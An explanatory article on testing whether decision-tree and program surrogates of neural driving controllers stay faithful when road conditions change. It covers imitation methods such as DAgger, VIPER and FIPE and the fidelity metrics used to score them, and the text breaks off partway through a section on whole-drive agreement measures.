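# Testing Whether a Simplified Explanation of a Learned Driving Controller Still Holds When the Road Changes

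## A learned driving controller, its explanation and a changed road

A learned driving controller is a neural network that turns camera images or other sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. Training adjusts a very large number of weights until the car drives acceptably, but inspecting those weights reveals almost nothing about what the car will do. People therefore explain the network with something simpler, either a decision tree or short program that imitates it, or a written account of why the car acted as it did. They usually check the explanation on the kind of road used in training, then rely on it to predict what the network will do on other roads.

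Suppose an engineer has trained a network to keep a car in its lane on dry roads, using a forward camera. The engineer records a few thousand moments from the network's drives and fits a small decision tree to them. The tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests to get from four measurements to an action: the car's distance from the lane centre, the angle between its heading and the road, its speed, and the curvature ahead. The tree fits on half a page, and its actions are close to the network's at almost all of the recorded moments. One branch eases off the throttle when the car is going fast and there is a sharp bend ahead. The engineer wants to know how the network will handle a wet road, reads that branch, and concludes that the network will slow down for wet bends.

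The engineer has compared the tree with the network only in dry-road situations. To predict how the network will drive on the wet road, the engineer must assume that its actions stay close to the tree's in every situation it would reach by driving that road itself. Some of those situations never came up in the dry, such as the car sliding wide with its nose towards the verge. To predict where the car ends up, the engineer must also assume that the small remaining differences do not compound during the drive. An engineer who takes the branch for the network's reason ("it slows because the road curves") also assumes that the network's throttle depends on the curve, and not on something that accompanied curves on the dry roads, such as the chevron boards that mark them.

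Agreement between a simplified explanation and the controller on dry roads doesn't show that they will agree when the road changes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) question the same inference for language models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Researchers simplify a network, find that the simplified version matches the original on familiar data, and hope that understanding the simplified version will let them predict how the original behaves on unfamiliar data.

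### The loop between car and controller

In machine learning, the network is called a *policy*, a function π. At each time step t it takes an observation oₜ and returns an action aₜ = π(oₜ). In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026), the observation is a camera image or a short sequence of images, and the action is a steering angle and a throttle value. Other systems return a planned path, a row of points ahead of the car, which a conventional controller converts into steering and throttle. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses this kind of set-up.

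Two more functions describe the world. Both depend on its *state* sₜ, which is everything that affects what happens next, including the car's position and speed, the grip under its tyres, and the intentions of nearby drivers. An observation function determines the camera image in each state, and the image usually leaves out part of the state. A transition function, or *dynamics*, determines the next state from the current state and the action.

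Together these make a loop. If the network steers a little late, the car drifts, the next image shows the lane from nearer its edge, and the network must act on that image. Testing is *closed loop* when the controller's actions move the car in this way, and one complete drive is a *rollout*. In *open-loop* testing, the controller receives a fixed recording, and the tester compares its outputs with what the recorded driver did. Open-loop testing needs few resources and no simulator, but *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of a driving benchmark, points out that the model's actions never affect what it sees next. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop testing does not measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover.

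So a controller partly determines its own future inputs. The situations that it reaches when it drives a given road itself are its *visited states*. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the probability of a whole drive τ as a product, which comes out as follows when expanded:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

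Here π(a|s) is the probability that the controller takes action a in state s. For simplicity, the formula has the controller choose actions directly from the state. The π factors alternate with transition factors, which describe the world. Replacing the network with the tree changes every π factor, and wetting the road changes every transition factor. Either change leads to different drives and so to different visited states. The engineer's prediction involves both changes at once.

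Data are *on-policy* for a controller if it reached the recorded situations by its own driving, and *off-policy* if another driver did. A recording of the network's drives is therefore on-policy for the network but off-policy for the tree that imitates it, and a log of human driving is off-policy for both. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) notes that fixed data sets in this field typically come from one or more other "behaviour policies". *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this difference as its first structural reason why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Open-loop scores rate a controller on the expert's states, while closed-loop scores rate it on the states that its own driving brings about. The road matters too, because even the network's own dry-road recordings do not cover the states it would visit in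 the wet.

### Four ways to change a road

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use driving to show how changes in the world affect the functions above. Weather and lighting change the observation function, the road surface changes the transition function, and the location changes where a drive can start. With traffic as a separate category, this gives four kinds of modified road.

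The simplest change is in appearance. Nightfall or streaks of rain change the image the network receives but not the road or the tyres. The same steering angle still turns the car exactly as before, but the network may act differently at a spot it used to handle well. The engineer's tree works from distances and angles. If a simulator supplies those directly, nightfall doesn't change the tree's inputs, so the tree and the network can choose different actions before the car has moved.

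Changes in dynamics are the reverse case. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, sets the friction coefficient (roughly, the largest grip force a tyre can deliver divided by the load on it) at 1.1 for dry asphalt and 0.86 under half a millimetre of water, and one of its policies was trained only on the dry value. Li and colleagues change the vehicle's mass instead. On a racetrack, worn tyres or a wet surface reduce grip, and according to *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an unchanged policy is then more likely to exceed the grip limit, especially in sharp corners. Past that limit, turning the wheel further produces no extra sideways force. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) therefore treats friction as an unknown parameter in lane keeping.

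A change in the road's grip alters the effects of the car's actions but, at least for the first instant, not the network's input. Given the same image, a network without memory returns the same action on wet asphalt as on dry, so the tree and the network agree at any one observation exactly as well as they did before. The change does affect which observations come up, because the car no longer goes where it used to.

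Sharper bends are a change of geometry. *NeuroDOB* (2025), a study of a neural steering controller, collects training data on one road map and tests on another with different curvature. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses a two-lane road on a flat grass field and describes each test road by a short list of curvature values. On a sharper bend, the camera shows a tighter curve than any in training. The car responds to the wheel as before, but the lane turns more sharply, so the steering angle that once kept the car centred leaves it near the edge. For a lane keeper, whose state includes the distance from the centre line, geometry therefore changes both the input and the effect of an action.

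Traffic also changes both the inputs a controller receives and the consequences of its actions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) holds the roads fixed and varies the surrounding drivers, who can be aggressive, normal, cautious or a mixture. The network then sees other cars in unfamiliar positions, and pulling out in front of an aggressive driver has different consequences from pulling out in front of a cautious one. Kirk and colleagues note that other road users can be modeled as part of the dynamics. If the other cars only replay a recording, they do not respond to the controller, and the second effect disappears. Traffic density also changes which states a driver visits. The example in *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is that even an ideal driver goes fast on an empty road and slowly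 on a packed one.

Outside a simulator, different kinds of change usually occur together. Snow hides the lane markings and reduces grip, and *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025) tests lane keeping with markings missing and a friction coefficient of 0.5. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. The engineer's wet road also combines two changes, because water shines in the camera image and reduces grip. A simulator can separate such changes. Mallak and Maalouf describe a driving environment by scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users, and count how many of the five differ from training. The benchmark *Fail2Drive* (2026) includes visual, geometric and behavioural changes, but not changes in grip,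 and pairs every changed route with an unchanged one at the same location.

### Describing a controller and replacing it

A *surrogate* is a simpler model that imitates the network and serves as its explanation. It returns an action for any situation, so a researcher could also use it to drive the car. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), for example, the researchers fit a tree to a large set of state–action pairs generated by a trained network. They justify using trees by arguing that a hierarchy of rules resembles the way people reason, and they cite studies with human subjects in support. A tree small enough to follow may imitate the network less closely, and *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) identifies balancing readability against accurate imitation as a major difficulty of the approach.

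A *written explanation*, such as "The car slowed because a pedestrian was about to step off the kerb", does not give an action for the next scene. It may come from a person, or from the driving model itself if that model is a *driving VLA*, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and outputs text reasoning together with a planned path. To test the explanation, a tester has to draw a prediction from it (without the pedestrian, the car would have kept its speed) and then make a *counterfactual edit*, which removes the pedestrian and keeps the rest of the scene fixed.

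Either sort of explanation can convince people without being true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), written about language-processing software, calls an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A text generator trained on explanations that humans wrote learns to sound right, but nothing in that training ties its sentences to the decision they are supposed to explain. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong. For a driving network, a faithful explanation is true of what the network does and of what its actions depend on. *Fidelity* is a narrower term for the measured degree of agreement between the surrogate and the network on a stated set of situations.

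Good driving is a third property, and people confuse it with faithfulness more easily than they confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Suppose the tree slows for wet bends but the network does not. The tree drives more safely, but it describes the network badly, and an engineer who trusts that description will send the network out in the rain. A tree that left the road at the same bend as the network, for the same reason, would drive poorly but would alert the engineer to the failure. Friedman and colleagues apply the same standard to language models and count a simplified stand-in that outperforms the original as a mismatch.

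Some researchers want a simpler controller that can replace the network, which is a reasonable aim. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) is meant to produce a decision tree that can take over from a network in keeping a pole upright, with no loss of control quality. The tree does keep the pole upright, but it switches rapidly between a few fixed forces where the network applies smooth corrections. It may well be an acceptable substitute, but it is wrong as an account of how the network uses force. A single study can also mix the aims of replacing and explaining a network. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), the researchers chose a tree for their test with 30 people partly because it outperformed the network at the game, then asked participants to work out the tree's next action. Success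 at that task shows that people can read the tree, but not whether they could predict the network's actions.

### Same action, same drive, same reasons

If a surrogate tree and a network chose the same action in every possible scene, they would produce the same drives on every road, and any edit to a scene would affect both alike. Nobody can check every scene, so the engineer's question of whether the tree describes the network becomes three questions: whether the two choose the same actions, whether they produce the same drives, and whether they respond alike to edits.

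The easiest thing to measure is whether the surrogate and the original controller choose the same action in a given situation. The SILVER study defines its fidelity score as the percentage of states in which the two output the same action. Steering and throttle vary continuously, so for driving the score has to use a tolerance or an average difference instead of an exact match. Either way, the result applies to the set of situations used to measure it, and changing the road changes that set.

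A researcher can also let the controller and its simplified explanation each drive, then compare the drives. A fair comparison needs *paired rollouts*, which begin from the same start and contain the same random events, so that a gust of wind or a braking lorry is not mistaken for a difference between controllers. Simulators make this possible. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) observe that an experimenter can run the same agent with and without an intervention in a deterministic simulator with fixed random seeds, and they liken the procedure to a crash test. Comparing actions alone is not enough, because a small steering difference can lead the two cars into different situations. Comparing drives alone can also miss differences in actions, since a car that twitches left and right may follow nearly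 the same line as one that steers smoothly.

The remaining question is whether the network and the tree base their actions on the same features of the scene. Suppose that every sharp bend on the dry training roads had chevron boards, and that the network slows for the boards while the tree slows for the curvature. They choose the same actions and produce the same drives as long as boards appear at every sharp bend and nowhere else. On a modified road with a sharp bend that has no boards, the tree slows and the network does not.

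No amount of further driving on the original roads would have revealed this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that a model's decision process cannot be observed directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. The same problem arises for game-playing networks in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021), because the nodes of a tree cannot be matched to the weights of a network. The paper instead scrambles the features that matter most to the tree and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. If it does, those features matter to the network too, though the network may still use them quite differently from the tree.

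## How a surrogate is fitted to a driving network

The simplest way to fit a surrogate is to copy recorded behaviour. The engineer with the half-page tree did exactly this, using a tree learner that searches for a tree to reproduce the recorded actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call this the traditional approach to imitation and write it as a minimisation. Let d(π) stand for the visited states of the network π. Let ℓ(s, π̂) be a penalty for any difference between the network and the surrogate π̂ in state s, for example 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Plain imitation picks the surrogate with the smallest average penalty over the network's visited states:

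π̂ = argmin E[ℓ(s, π̂)], with s drawn from d(π)

Most of the studies below use a tree learner called CART (Classification and Regression Trees). CART starts with all the examples in one group and tries tests of the form "is this measurement below this threshold?". It keeps the test that leaves the two groups least mixed, then repeats the procedure inside each group until the tree reaches its size limit. A common measure of mixing is the Gini index, which *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) defines as 1 − Σp², where each p is the share of the group's examples with a particular action. A group in which the network always brakes scores 0, and a group split evenly between braking and coasting scores 0.5.

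The weakness of plain imitation lies in d(π), because a record of the network's drives is off-policy for the surrogate. Ross and colleagues explain that a single mistake can lead the learner to observations that appear nowhere in the demonstrations, causing further mistakes. A tree that turns in late for a left-hand bend ends up near the outer edge of the lane. If the network never ran wide there, the recording has no example of its action in that position, and the tree has to extrapolate from examples in the middle of the lane.

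### Letting the surrogate drive

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) to supply the missing examples. Their own teachers were a human player, who steered a kart in a 3D racing game, and a planning program for *Super Mario Bros.* With a driving network as the teacher, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Let the network drive, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
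2. Fit a surrogate to this record.
3. Let the surrogate drive, and record the states that it visits.
4. Compute the network's action in each of those states, and store that action as the label, whatever the surrogate did there.
5. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, and fit a fresh surrogate to the whole pool.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds, and return the surrogate that scores best on validation data.

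In the late-turn example, step 3 takes the car to the outer edge, and step 4 records how the network steers from there. The next tree must then fit that example. Because the pool keeps growing, each new tree must also fit the states that earlier trees reached.

Early surrogates are trained on little data and make mistakes that lead them to states a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues therefore allow the teacher to drive part of the time in early rounds. They report that the simplest version, in which the teacher drives only in the first round, often works best in practice. Labelling is much less work with a network as the teacher than with a person, since each state takes one evaluation of the network.

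Another way to reach unfamiliar states is to disturb the teacher. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a pole-balancing study, added random noise to the network's forces during data collection. The noise pushed the pole close to falling, so the data included recoveries that an undisturbed run would not have contained. The disturbed states still cluster around the network's own path, whereas DAgger collects the states that the surrogate's errors lead to.

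### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger penalises every disagreement alike. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) wanted trees small enough for a computer to prove things about them, such as that a game-playing controller never loses. They found that DAgger produced much larger trees than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses the estimate of how good each action is that comes with many networks trained by trial and error, which DAgger ignores.

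This estimate is the *Q-function*. Training gives the controller a reward at each step, which for a car might be high for fast progress and low for drifting off centre. Q(s, a) is the total reward that the network would collect from state s onwards if it took action a now and followed its own policy afterwards. V(s) is the same total when the network also chooses the present action itself. With R(s) for the reward in state s and P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′,

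Q(s, a) = R(s) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a,

which is the reward at stake if the surrogate picks the worst available action there. Take some invented numbers. On an empty straight, the Q-values of steering slightly left, straight on and slightly right might be 99, 100 and 99, so the weight is 1. At the entry to a sharp bend, braking might be worth 90, coasting 70 and accelerating 10, so the weight is 80.

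VIPER takes as inputs the driving environment, the network, its Q-function, a number of drives per round M and a number of rounds N. It then works like this:

1. Start with an empty pool of examples, and make the network the first driver.
2. Let the current driver complete M drives, label every visited state with the network's action, and add the pairs to the pool.
3. Draw a new training set from the pool, choosing each example with probability proportional to w(s).
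4. Train a CART tree on the drawn set, and make this tree the next driver.
5. After N rounds, compare the N trees by cross-validation and return the best one.

With the invented weights, step 3 draws the bend entry 80 times as often as the straight. CART needs no change, because on average the redrawn set has the same effect as a weighted penalty. Vasic and colleagues, who build on VIPER, define the best tree in the last step as the one that earns the most reward.

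The resulting trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's and played a version of the video game Pong perfectly when given the ball and paddle positions as numbers. They could still have several hundred nodes, so they were better suited to automated verification than to human reading.

### Programs built from switching controllers

A surrogate can also be a short program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) fitted such programs to a network that raced a simulated car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. The network and the programs used readings from 29 sensors, including engine speed and position on the track, but no camera images, and returned values for steering and acceleration.

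The building block is the *PID controller*, a standard device in engineering that holds a reading near a target. It adds up three terms: a proportional term for the present gap between target and reading, an integral term for the sum of recent gaps, and a derivative term for how fast the reading is changing. The researchers wrote down a grammar that fixes the shape of every permitted program and leaves the details open. In simplified notation it is:

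```
E  =  C   or   if B then E else E
C  =  c1 × proportional + c2 × integral + c3 × derivative
B  =  c0 + c1 × sensor1 + ... + ck × sensork > 0,
      or two such conditions joined by "and" or "or"
```

A program E is either one PID controller or a set of them, with sensor conditions that determine which one is active. The search has to find the conditions, the sensors and all the constants.

Verma and colleagues call their search method Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS). The network first drives one lap to create a record of situations and actions. The search then finds several programs whose actions are close to the network's on that record, runs each on the track, and starts from the one with the highest *return*, meaning total reward. In each cycle after that, the current program drives a lap, and the search adds the network's action for every situation on that lap to the record,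 much as in DAgger. It then generates variants of the current program, shorter ones first, by blanking out its constants and regenerating some of its parts.

For each variant, the search then uses Bayesian optimisation to choose constants that minimise the distance between the variant's actions and the network's, summed over the whole record. This method tries a few settings, builds a statistical model of how the distance depends on them, and uses the model to pick the next setting to try. The variant with the smallest distance becomes the current program and drives a lap to measure its return. When the return no longer improves, the search stops and outputs the previous program. The search also uses return to choose its starting point.

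Here is one of the programs for acceleration, which the search found on a track called Aalborg, rewritten with names in place of symbols:

```
if TrackPos is between -0.001 and 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 × (target − RPM)
             +  0.01 × (sum of target − RPM over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the centre line, and RPM is the engine speed, both on the simulator's own scale. The program holds the engine near 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and near 0.40 otherwise. If the engine has been running steadily at 0.40, the output on the centre line is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.16, so the car speeds up gently, and off the line the output is 0. The last term has the strongest effect, subtracting 0.49 if engine speed rises by 0.01 between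 two readings.

Someone who took this program as an explanation would conclude that the network drives a little more slowly when the car is off centre and cuts the throttle when the engine speeds up suddenly, including when the wheels start to spin on a wet track. The program doesn't use 27 of the sensors or refer to the bend ahead. All of this is true of the program, but how much of it is true of the network depends on what the search rewarded.

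When Verma and colleagues switched off the step that adds the program's own laps to the record, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap on either of two training tracks. With no network to imitate, the search found a slow program for the easier track and none for Aalborg. Imitation clearly helped the search, but the final programs still drove quite differently from the network. On Aalborg, the network lapped in about 110 seconds and the program in about 159. The standard deviation of the steering commands, which measures how much the steering varies, was 0.90 for the network and 0.25 for the program.

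### Driving well or copying well

Verma and colleagues present the smoother steering as an advantage, which it is for a replacement controller. They also say that NDPS uses the network only as a guide towards the program with the highest reward, whereas imitation learning aims to match the demonstrations perfectly. The search can therefore leave some of the network's behaviour out of the explanation. If two programs have lap times within a second of each other, it returns the one with fewer if-statements. Suppose a branch of the program captures the network's habit of lifting off the throttle beside a certain kind of barrier. If the habit changes the lap time by less than a second, the search drops that branch.

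VIPER's weights have a similar but less obvious effect. They would make no difference to a tree of unlimited size, which could match the network in every recorded state. A small tree has to disagree with the network somewhere, and the weights push its errors into states where the network estimates that errors reduce reward only slightly. That is sensible if the tree is going to drive, but it leaves gaps in the tree as a description of the network. Consider a car that is already sliding and will leave the road whatever the controller does. Every action there has the same Q-value, so the weight is 0 and VIPER never draws the state for training. The tree is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the network brakes or accelerates in such a slide.

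Choosing the final tree by reward also favors driving well over matching the network, because a tree that gets round a bend earns more reward than one that runs off the road where the network does.

Bastani and colleagues justify their choice with a toy example in which selecting by simple agreement picks the worse controller. The teacher earns a reward of T over a run whose length grows in proportion to T. One candidate always goes left and earns nothing, even though the share of steps on which it disagrees with the teacher shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The other always goes right and earns within one point of the teacher, but its share of disagreements does not shrink. The argument is sound for choosing a controller to replace the teacher. However, neither candidate is much use for explaining what the teacher does, because always going left gets the few decisions that determine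 the whole reward wrong, and always going right earns nearly the same reward through different actions.

Some later work moves further from the original network. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, directly compute the size-limited tree with the highest return, without imitating a teacher. They find that trees fitted by imitation perform significantly worse, because such trees use part of their limited size on states that they never reach when they drive. Covering those states doesn't help a controller, but it may help an explanation, since the network may reach them even if the tree does not, and a modified road may lead either of them there. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, note that copying a network into a program can lose a lot of performance. Their method adds a neural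 correction to the current program, trains the correction for reward, fits a new program to the combination, and repeats. After a few rounds, the program no longer imitates the network it was meant to explain.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object to this drift. They argue that methods like VIPER pursue reward throughout and never explicitly model how closely the extracted rules follow the network, so that the rules often fail to explain its decisions. Their method, FIPE, changes the quantity that the fitting procedure tries to raise. From the return U it subtracts a charge for deviating from the network:

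U − η · (π(a|s) − π̂(a|s))²

Here π(a|s) and π̂(a|s) are the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to action a in state s, and η sets how heavily deviation counts. The formula still includes return, so FIPE puts more weight on fidelity while also rewarding performance. It keeps a new surrogate only if this adjusted score improves. It stores at most ten candidates and regularly runs small tests to remove the weakest.

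Liu and colleagues tested FIPE in the strategy game StarCraft II, not in driving. In a small battle, the FIPE tree chose the network's action 89% of the time, compared with 72% for a DAgger tree and 66% for a VIPER tree. The results were less clear in a larger battle with eight units. The researchers also tried FIPE with two surrogates other than trees. Nearest neighbours copies the action from the most similar recorded situations, and a support vector machine draws boundaries between groups of situations.

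| Surrogate (larger battle) | Same action as the network | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |

FIPE agrees with the network only about two and a half percentage points more often than the other trees do here. More notably, all five surrogates agree with the network about equally often, but their success ranges from almost none to nearly four games in five. Agreement averaged over situations doesn't show which situations a surrogate gets wrong, and errors in a handful of them can decide the outcome of a game or a bend.

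### What a recent rule extractor measures

Some of these tools are hard to apply to steering and throttle because both are continuous. VIPER needs a Q-value or, failing that, the network's probability for each action, and a network that outputs one steering angle provides neither. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules for continuous actions without using a Q-function. Each rule applies in one region of the state space and gives the action as a linear formula. For a pole-balancing or driving task, the formula might combine an angle with its rate of change.

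The borders of the regions can also be slanted, which lets a single test combine several measurements, such as offset from the lane centre and heading. Ordinary CART trees test one measurement at a time, so they can only approximate a slanted border in steps. Vasic and colleagues show the effect on a grid where the right move depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on. A VIPER tree needed 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid, while their model with a slanted border needed 3 for both.

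ORCAID takes its data from the network's own runs but resamples them first. A controller spends most of its time in a few regions, for example near the starting position, and a model fitted to the raw record would mostly describe those. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore group the visited states into clusters, pick cluster centres at random, add a little random noise, and compute the network's action at each resulting point. They then run a DAgger-style loop in which the rules control the task, and keep only the states where the rules' action is far from the network's. The loop ends when no such states remain or when a refit lowers the average reward. In the second case they keep the previous version, even if the refit copied the network more closely.

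They then report three things for each surrogate: the mean squared difference between its actions and the network's on test data, the ratio of its reward to the network's, and the number of parameters it uses. The tests cover nine standard control tasks, from a car that must rock its way out of a valley to simulated running robots. On the valley task, two rules matched the network's performance. Surrogates whose actions were closer to the network's did not always have a better reward ratio, which the researchers attribute to small deviations that build up over a run. Reporting both measures lets a reader see when a surrogate does well on one and badly on the other.

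### Whoever drives, the road is the same

All of these methods collect their data from driving on the original road. NDPS treats each racing track as a separate environment and fits a program to one track at a time. DAgger and VIPER collect states that the network would never reach by itself, such as the car at the outer edge after a late turn, but the surrogate reaches them on a bend of the training road, on dry asphalt and in the training light. The noise in the pole-balancing study and in ORCAID spreads the data only a little way around the training runs.

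The scores come from the original road as well. The transition probabilities P in the definition of Q are those of the dry road, so a weight of 80 at a bend entry measures how much return a mistake there would lose on dry asphalt. In the wet, a moment of throttle that was almost harmless in the dry might spin the car, and its weight would be quite different. The returns used to choose between trees and the laps used to settle an engine-speed target of 0.44 also come from the dry road. The engineer could repeat the whole procedure on a wet track, since the network returns an action for any state. That would yield a second tree, fitted to wet driving, but the engineer would still not know whether the first tree had described the network correctly in the wet.

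## Measures of agreement and the situations they are taken on

To measure agreement, the engineer has to decide how to score the gap between the tree's action and the network's in one situation, and which situations to average that score over. Papers usually give the scoring rule as a formula. The choice of situations gets less attention, even though it determines whether the result is relevant to a wet road.

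### Scoring one action against another

Suppose the controller picks from a short list such as brake, coast and accelerate. Fidelity is then the share of situations in which the surrogate and the network pick the same action. Write π for the network, π̂ for the surrogate, and μ for the distribution that the test situations come from, which fixes how often each kind of situation turns up:

F(μ) = E[match(s)], with s drawn from μ,

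where match(s) is 1 if π̂(s) = π(s) and 0 otherwise.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used this score for networks that steer a team of simulated drones. They fitted a decision tree to each network using 100,000 recorded decisions, compared the two on 20,000 others from the same environment, and found 97.9% agreement. The trees were large, with about 1,800 branching points each at a depth limit of 15, and could use 50 hand-designed measurements. Agreement was 78.2% when the trees could use only the drones' raw observations.

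The percentage of moments in which a surrogate matches the network can hide errors on rare actions. If the network brakes in 3 of every 100 recorded moments, a tree that never brakes can still score 97%. *ReShap* (2026) fits simple surrogates to game-playing networks, and its recordings for one training method contained only one action in two of the games. A surrogate that always returned that action would score 100% on such a recording without showing what the network does in other situations.

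Scoring each action separately exposes this. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) evaluates its extracted rules on the network's recorded states and reports accuracy, recall and F1. Recall for braking is the share of the network's braking moments in which the rules also brake, so it is 0 for the tree that never brakes. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the rules' braking moments in which the network also brakes. The paper also reports how many states no rule covers, since a list of rules, unlike a tree, can leave a situation without an action.

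For continuous actions such as steering, the usual score is the mean squared error:

MSE(μ) = E[(π(s) − π̂(s))²], with s drawn from μ.

Surrogates with the same mean squared error (MSE) can behave very differently. A tree that is always 1 degree off has an MSE of 1. So does a tree that is exactly right 99% of the time and 10 degrees off the other 1%, but the second tree may drive the car off the road.

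An MSE also depends on the units, which is why some researchers divide it by how much the network's own actions vary. The result is R²:

R²(μ) = 1 − E[(π(s) − π̂(s))²] / Var(π(s)).

An R² of 1 means that the surrogate copies the network perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant equal to the network's average action. R² is one minus the MSE divided by the variance of the network's actions, so it can change with the road even when the MSE doesn't. For example, a tree with an MSE of 1 on every road would have an R² of 0.5 on a nearly straight road where the variance of the network's steering is 2, and 0.98 on a mountain road where the variance is 50. Anyone comparing roads by R² should therefore look at the MSE as well.

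### Four sets of situations

All three formulas contain μ, so a score is incomplete unless μ is specified. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this explicit when they compare networks from separate training runs of the same algorithm. They define the disagreement between two policies as an average over a reference distribution of states, and they use the states that the trained policies visit as that reference.

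For a surrogate and a modified road, there are four natural choices of μ, because either controller can do the driving on either road.

| | Original road | Modified road |
|---|---|---|
| States the network visits | Recordings of the network's own drives, the usual source of published fidelity scores | The situations a prediction about the network has to cover |
| States the surrogate visits | The extra situations that DAgger and VIPER collect | Where the surrogate would end up, which the network may never reach |

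Most published scores come from the original-road column, including Farooq and Iqbal's 97.9% and the action errors that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report for their extracted rules. Moving to another cell can change the score even when neither controller changes. Suppose the tree and the network always agree on straights and agree 60% of the time in bends. If bends make up a tenth of the recording, fidelity is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96%. On a road where half the moments are in bends, it is 80%. An engineer with separate figures for straights and bends could calculate this in advance, but could not do so for a situation that the original road never produced, such as a slide with the nose towards the verge.

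Predicting the network's behavior on a wet road requires the states the network itself visits there, because the states the surrogate tree visits can be misleading. Suppose the tree brakes before a wet bend and the network does not. When the tree drives, the two controllers disagree for about a second before the bend. After that the car is moving slowly in the middle of its lane, where both would steer alike, so fidelity over the whole drive might be 98%. When the network drives, the car enters the bend too fast and slides, and the tree's action differs from the network's for most of the slide. Fidelity on this drive might be 60%, and only this drive includes the slide, which the engineer needed to know about.

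The network and the surrogate are guaranteed to visit the same states only when they agree perfectly. If both start at the same point, face the same random events and have no randomness in their own choices, then agreeing in the first state means they take the same action and reach the same second state, and so on to the end of the drive. Complete agreement on the states the network visits therefore means that the surrogate would visit exactly those states too. At 99% agreement, this reasoning holds only until the first disagreement, after which the two cars may separate at a rate that depends on the road.

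To fill the top right cell, someone has to let the network drive on the modified road and record it. The surrogate does not have to drive, only to return an action for each recorded state. *xSRL* (2024), which explains a controller with a graph, includes a similar test. The researchers simulated about 2,000 time steps for each of several agents, including one controller with and without a "50% attack", and computed action fidelity for each. However, they averaged over five graphs for each agent, so the scores measure how well a graph fits its own agent. A test of the engineer's tree would instead score the dry-road tree on the wet-road drives.

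A test on held-out data can still belong in the original-road column. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a tree trained on one has in effect seen the other. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), which fits surrogates to language-model agents acting in groups, separates several kinds of test for this reason. In one, which the researchers call a reproducibility check, the same condition appears in both training and test. A stricter one leaves out whole conditions, which for driving would mean whole roads. The strictest tests whether the surrogate predicts new group runs that it had no part in producing. The researchers warn that accuracy on a test set doesn't show that the surrogate can replace an agent in a running group, because its own actions would change the inputs it receives.

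### Agreement over a whole drive

Action fidelity compares the controllers one moment at a time. Three other measures compare paired rollouts of the network and the surrogate:

- Trajectory agreement is the average distance between the two cars at matching times, (1/T) Σ |xₜ − x̂ₜ|, where xₜ and x̂ₜ are their positions at time t and T is the number of time steps.
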